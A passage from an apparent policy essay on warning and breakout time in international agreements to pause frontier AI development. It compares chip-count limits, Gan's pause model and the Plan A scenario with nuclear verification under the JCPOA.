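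They would also accuse many innocent people. Each year, a system that watched eight billion people and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 would produce 800,000 false suspects for about one real plot.

The economist Robin Hanson, answering an early version of the argument in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier for small groups, and warns that relying too much on governance has serious dangers of its own. His doubt about the trend was easier to defend in 2018 than it is now, though novices with AI still mostly failed in the laboratory trial described earlier. His warning about governance still applies, because whoever controlled a worldwide surveillance system could use it to suppress opposition indefinitely, and a permanent tyranny might be as bad as some of the disasters the system was meant to prevent. Bostrom also acknowledges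 this danger.

Bostrom's argument is strongest as a conditional. If a technology let any of thousands of people kill millions, and no defence worked against it, ordinary policing would fail. That isn't a good reason to build the surveillance system before anyone has found such a technology, particularly as moderately effective surveillance would do much of the harm and provide little of the safety. Bostrom answers that it may be too late to start building once the technology appears. Better public health is worth having whether or not he is right, so it avoids this dilemma for biological weapons.

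### A state, a small group or a surprise

| Answer | State programme | Small group | Weapon nobody has foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier alarm | Weak, because a state can make its own inputs | Strong if most suppliers screen | Weak, because nobody knows what to flag |
| Automatic response | Useful for sanctions, dangerous for force | Useful for holding orders and closing accounts | Nobody has defined the trigger |
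| Denied inputs | Slows the programme | Strong if the inputs are scarce | Works only by luck |
| Protection | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm | Works if the weapon harms people in a familiar way |
| Retaliation | Strong if investigators can identify the state | Weak | Weak until investigators understand the attack |
| Strikes or policing | Possible, at the risk of war | Depends on finding the group | Depends on noticing suspicious people, since the work may look harmless |

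Several moderate defences can together provide strong protection against a small group. Suppose screening DNA orders stops 70 percent of attempts, police stop half of the rest, and masks, clean air and vaccines prevent 80 percent of the deaths from any attack that gets through. Then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3 percent, of the deaths expected without these defences would still occur. A state that makes its own DNA and protects its scientists from foreign police would face only the last of these defences, so 20 percent of the deaths would occur unless fear of retaliation deterred it.

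The estimate for an unforeseen weapon could be anywhere from 3 to 100 percent. A new airborne disease would still have to get past the filters, even if no screening list included it. Filters would not help against a new kind of software attack, so people would depend on whether hospitals, banks and power companies could keep working without the systems it disabled.

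## Can limits on AI itself be designed around warning time?

No defence against an unforeseen weapon is dependable, so some authors would limit the AI that might invent one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt the most advanced AI development. They mainly fear superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, which they think could cause human extinction. They say a halt would also reduce misuse, including the development of new biological weapons.

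Like a limit on enrichment, such a treaty works only if the other members have time to respond to a secret violation.

### What inspectors could count

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them and a great deal of electricity, which can be slow to get. In a financial model by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a data centre's returns depend more on how soon it can get power than on energy costs or tax incentives. Inspectors can count chips and visit buildings, much as they do with centrifuges.

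The draft treaty bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, and it requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It also bans keeping a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The time a violator needs to cross the upper line comes from the same kind of division as breakout time:

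training time = operations needed ÷ operations the chips do per second

The table assumes that each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its peak, and that the chips work together perfectly. The last column uses a historical trend, cited by Scher and colleagues, in which the operations needed for a given capability fall by two-thirds each year.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to train an equally capable model three years later |
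|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 67 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 26 hours |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 15 minutes |

The last column shows why the draft treaty also restricts research into better AI algorithms.

Training a model past the limit would break the treaty, but the model would not necessarily be dangerous. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already exceeded the limit, using about 4 × 10^24 operations. Nobody knows how much training a dangerous model would take, so AI has no equivalent of the significant quantity. Scher and colleagues set their limit low for that reason.

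Scher and colleagues also discuss the objection that leaving existing chips in place makes breakout time too short. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using today's AI, and they rely on verification and enforcement to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

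### A leader, a follower and a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), is the most detailed attempt to calculate warning time for such a pause. In his main example, one country leads in AI and another, the follower, is six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their models' capabilities while continuing safety research.

Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the paused leader if it secretly resumed development. It does the same job as breakout time in a nuclear agreement. The leader's response is to restart its own development, which it has to do while it is still ahead:

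detection time + restart time < catch-up time

Gan starts with a catch-up time of 12 months, twice the follower's 6-month lag. Both numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Catching up takes longer than the lag because a follower makes much of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer.

A simplified version with constant research speeds shows how this works. Suppose the leader stops when the follower is 100 points behind. Each month the follower gains 3.4 points from its own research and closes 13.2 percent of the remaining gap by learning from the leader. At first it gains 16.6 points a month, and at that pace it would catch up in six months. But it learns less from the leader as the gap shrinks, so after six months it is still 31 points behind and needs another six months to catch up.

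### Why the leader's time runs out

The pause stops capability research, but it doesn't stop either country from installing more chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause therefore has the same gap to close but can close it faster.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time |
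|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

An inspection system that takes ten months to detect a violation would be fast enough on the first day. A year later it would be too slow by more than a month, even though neither country's AI had improved.

The JCPOA avoided this problem for its first ten years by capping Iran's centrifuges as well as its uranium. Gan's pause is more like a deal that stops enrichment but lets a state keep installing centrifuges.

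### What it takes to deter cheating

Gan then asks whether both countries would willingly join the agreement and keep to it. He gives a country a score of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country ends its pause and both get 1.0.

If p is the chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating pays no better than cooperating when:

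3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p = 2.5

This gives p = 0.32. That chance of timely detection is enough because a cheat gains only 0.7 if it escapes but loses 1.5 if caught.

Monitoring in the model works like the random inspections described earlier. At an average rate of m discoveries a month, the chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). At the start, when w is 12 months, a rate of one discovery every 31 months gives the necessary 32 percent. Two years later, when w is 5.7 months, the same 32 percent requires one discovery every 15 months.

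Better monitoring costs more, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 points it gains by cooperating instead of racing. At Gan's assumed cost, 1.5 points pays for one discovery every 18 months. At that rate, monitoring has a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat within 6.9 months, a period Gan calls the critical window. Catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and after that deterring a cheat would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

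| Change to the example | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | Month 25.5 |

Halving the cost shortens the critical window to 3.4 months. The limit at month 31.8 comes instead from the length of Gan's pause, which is 36 months. After month 31.8, the pause would end before the follower could catch up.

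In the main example, the leader restarts at the moment of discovery, which is optimistic given how long governments took to respond in the nuclear cases. A delay of two months, about the length of the JCPOA's snapback procedure, shortens the agreement by eight months. With a six-month delay, the agreement could not start at all, because catch-up time would have to be at least 12.9 months.

Deterring a violation also takes much less monitoring than giving timely warning of one. With a 32 percent chance of detection, 68 percent of attempts would still succeed. Catching 90 percent of them would take six times as much monitoring, which at the start of the pause would lower each country's payoff by 5.2 points, more than three times what it gains by cooperating. Even the most monitoring either country would accept gives only a 49 percent chance of timely detection in the first year. Gan's agreement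 therefore deters a government that weighs the odds as he assumes, but gives poor protection against one that doesn't.

### How firm is month 18.9?

The date depends on scores that Gan chose for illustration, and he says that two of the values behind them are not based on any evidence. Small changes in these inputs can move the date a lot. For example, if the leader could expect 55 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the date would fall to month 10.8.

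A race can be so dangerous that the leader's threat to restart development is not believable. The AI Futures Project's worked example puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if a country develops AI at full speed. When Gan uses the risks that follow from this figure, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, once safety research has made racing less risky, and cooperation lasts only until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, cooperation is worth less and lasts only 0.1 months.

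Gan also points out that a follower who overtakes a paused leader may still lose the race. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower gets ahead. But in his calibration the leader restarts on schedule and is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The warning rule matters in this case only if a country can use a temporary lead, for instance to attack its rival. The model also treats every discovery of cheating as public and true, so it leaves out the false alarms and arguments over evidence that took up so much time in the nuclear cases.

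The finding that the window shrinks is much better supported than the date. The window shrinks because computing power grows during the pause, and this happens in all of Gan's variations. The problem is worse between similar rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not begin at the assumed cost of monitoring.

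### Two kinds of breakout in Plan A

Gan built his example partly to test *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Under the group's Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and move on to superintelligence in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, and inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres.

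A violator could use hidden chips, the equivalent of sneak-out. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. If these estimates are right, inspectors would have years to find the project.

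The 98.5 percent figure may be optimistic, because the method relies partly on tracing chips through the makers' customer records, which are least reliable for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power.

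A violator could also break out openly, by seizing its own declared data centres. Plan A makes this route faster because it lets computing power grow while holding back software. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates the effect from the AI Futures Project's own figures. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled burst of AI-driven AI research about five times faster. If that burst would take a year without the build-up, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

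Plan A therefore relies on a very fast response. New American data centres would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and new Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission messages from the rival country to keep working. If one side cheated, the other could cut off the messages and destroy the data centres. The 1946 plan for international control spread nuclear plants among nations for a similar reason.

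Forethought doubts that this would work. Detection might take days, and a violator could disable the switches beforehand and send troops to defend its data centres. The injured country might also decide not to act. If it did act, both sides would lose their data centres, and to prevent quick rebuilding they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

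The last objection seems the strongest, given how governments have handled nuclear violations that they could have answered with far less sacrifice. Forethought suggests letting AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would save time, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world's economy. Withholding the permission messages is a better candidate for an automatic response, because the rival can switch the chips back on if the alarm proves false.

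An alternative is to cap chips and let software improve slowly. Forethought leans towards starting this way, because governments could add chips later more easily than they could destroy them. But better algorithms are likely to leak to secret projects. The JCPOA's drafters made a similar trade between breakout and sneak-out when they let Iran store its surplus centrifuges.

Slower growth in chips would help. Under Plan A, computing power grows by about 60 percent a year from 2034, while in Gan's model it quadruples each year. Using Plan A's growth rate in Gan's model, with everything else unchanged, would lengthen the 18.9 months to at least 57, close to the five years Plan A needs. But the 12-month starting figure might not hold in 2035, when the follower would have over a hundred times as much computing power as in 2030.

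Plan A also aims to stop any one project from building an overwhelming lead, which works against warning time because, in Gan's model, a lead gives a country time to respond. The plan would do this by publishing training methods and letting companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

### How much notice should a country give?

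A country can also leave an agreement openly. The NPT requires three months' notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, works out a notice period for AI by imagining that a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. Members need to be free to resume development before that country finishes the data centre.

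The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about 4 months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. Finke recommends 4 months' notice. With 12 months' notice, an outsider that built a data centre in 4 months could train its models for 8 months before the members were free to respond.

Members that want to stay, however, would like a long notice period, because it gives them warning time. But four months is also enough for the departing country to build its own data centre and have it ready on the day its obligations end. An agreement could reduce this problem by banning new construction during the notice period and letting the other members restart on the same day. Neither step would help much if the departing country already had the data centres it needed, as it would under Plan A.

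Finke's figure assumes that members can't predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. If they could track chips worldwide, they would see it coming and could agree to a longer notice period.

### How chips differ from uranium

| Difference from uranium | Effect on warning | Could an agreement manage it? |
|---|---|---|
| The stock of chips grows quickly | Shortens catch-up time | Yes, by capping production |
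| The same chips serve customers and train models | Slows confirmation | Partly, with better monitoring |
| Training can be spread over many sites | Slows detection | Partly, by tracking chips from the factory |
| Algorithms keep improving | Shortens training time | Only by restricting research |
| People can copy a finished model | Leaves little to recover afterwards | Only by securing it beforehand |

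A cap on chips would be the closest match to the JCPOA's limits on centrifuges, and in some ways it would be easier to check. Only a few factories in the world can make advanced AI chips, and engineers can design a chip to work only with permission. The obstacle is that AI companies and their customers want as many chips as they can get, whereas Iran's economy hardly needed the centrifuges it gave up.

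Civilian use complicates inspection more for chips than for centrifuges, because inspectors have no test as simple as a particle sample to show whether a chip is running a model for customers or training a new one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to tell the difference. Inspectors could rerun part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also limit how much data flows between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to serve users but too little to train a large model.

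Scher and Thiergart thought the limit on data flow would need only minor changes to existing technology. A secure processor that monitors each chip might be ready for testing within two years. But they found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research. Until those methods exist, inspectors would have to rely on visits, cameras, interviews and whistleblowers, which require much more access to each country's data centres.

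Looking for large buildings is a poor way to detect training that is spread across sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together. By the calculation above, even one such site could reach the draft treaty's upper limit in about six days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose tracking chips from the factory onwards. That works for new chips, but governments would have to find existing chips before they could track them.

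Improving algorithms are harder to manage. The separative work needed to make a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium is the same today as in 1945, so negotiators could rely on the same calculation for the whole life of the JCPOA. An AI limit set in operations gets weaker every year as algorithms improve, sometimes suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. They would ban the relevant research and check compliance through interviews and intelligence, on the grounds that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. But an idea is much harder to detect than a centrifuge hall, and a ban would also block useful work. If progress continued anyway, consumer computers would eventually be enough to build the restricted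 systems, and counting chips in data centres would no longer give any warning.

Copying shortens the time available to stop a violator. Unlike enriched uranium, a trained model is ready to use, and its weights, the numbers that make it work, can be stored on ordinary drives. Once someone has copied them to an unknown place, destroying the data centre doesn't get them back. Forethought expects a violator to copy out its results continuously during training, so even a response that arrives before training ends may leave the violator with a head start.
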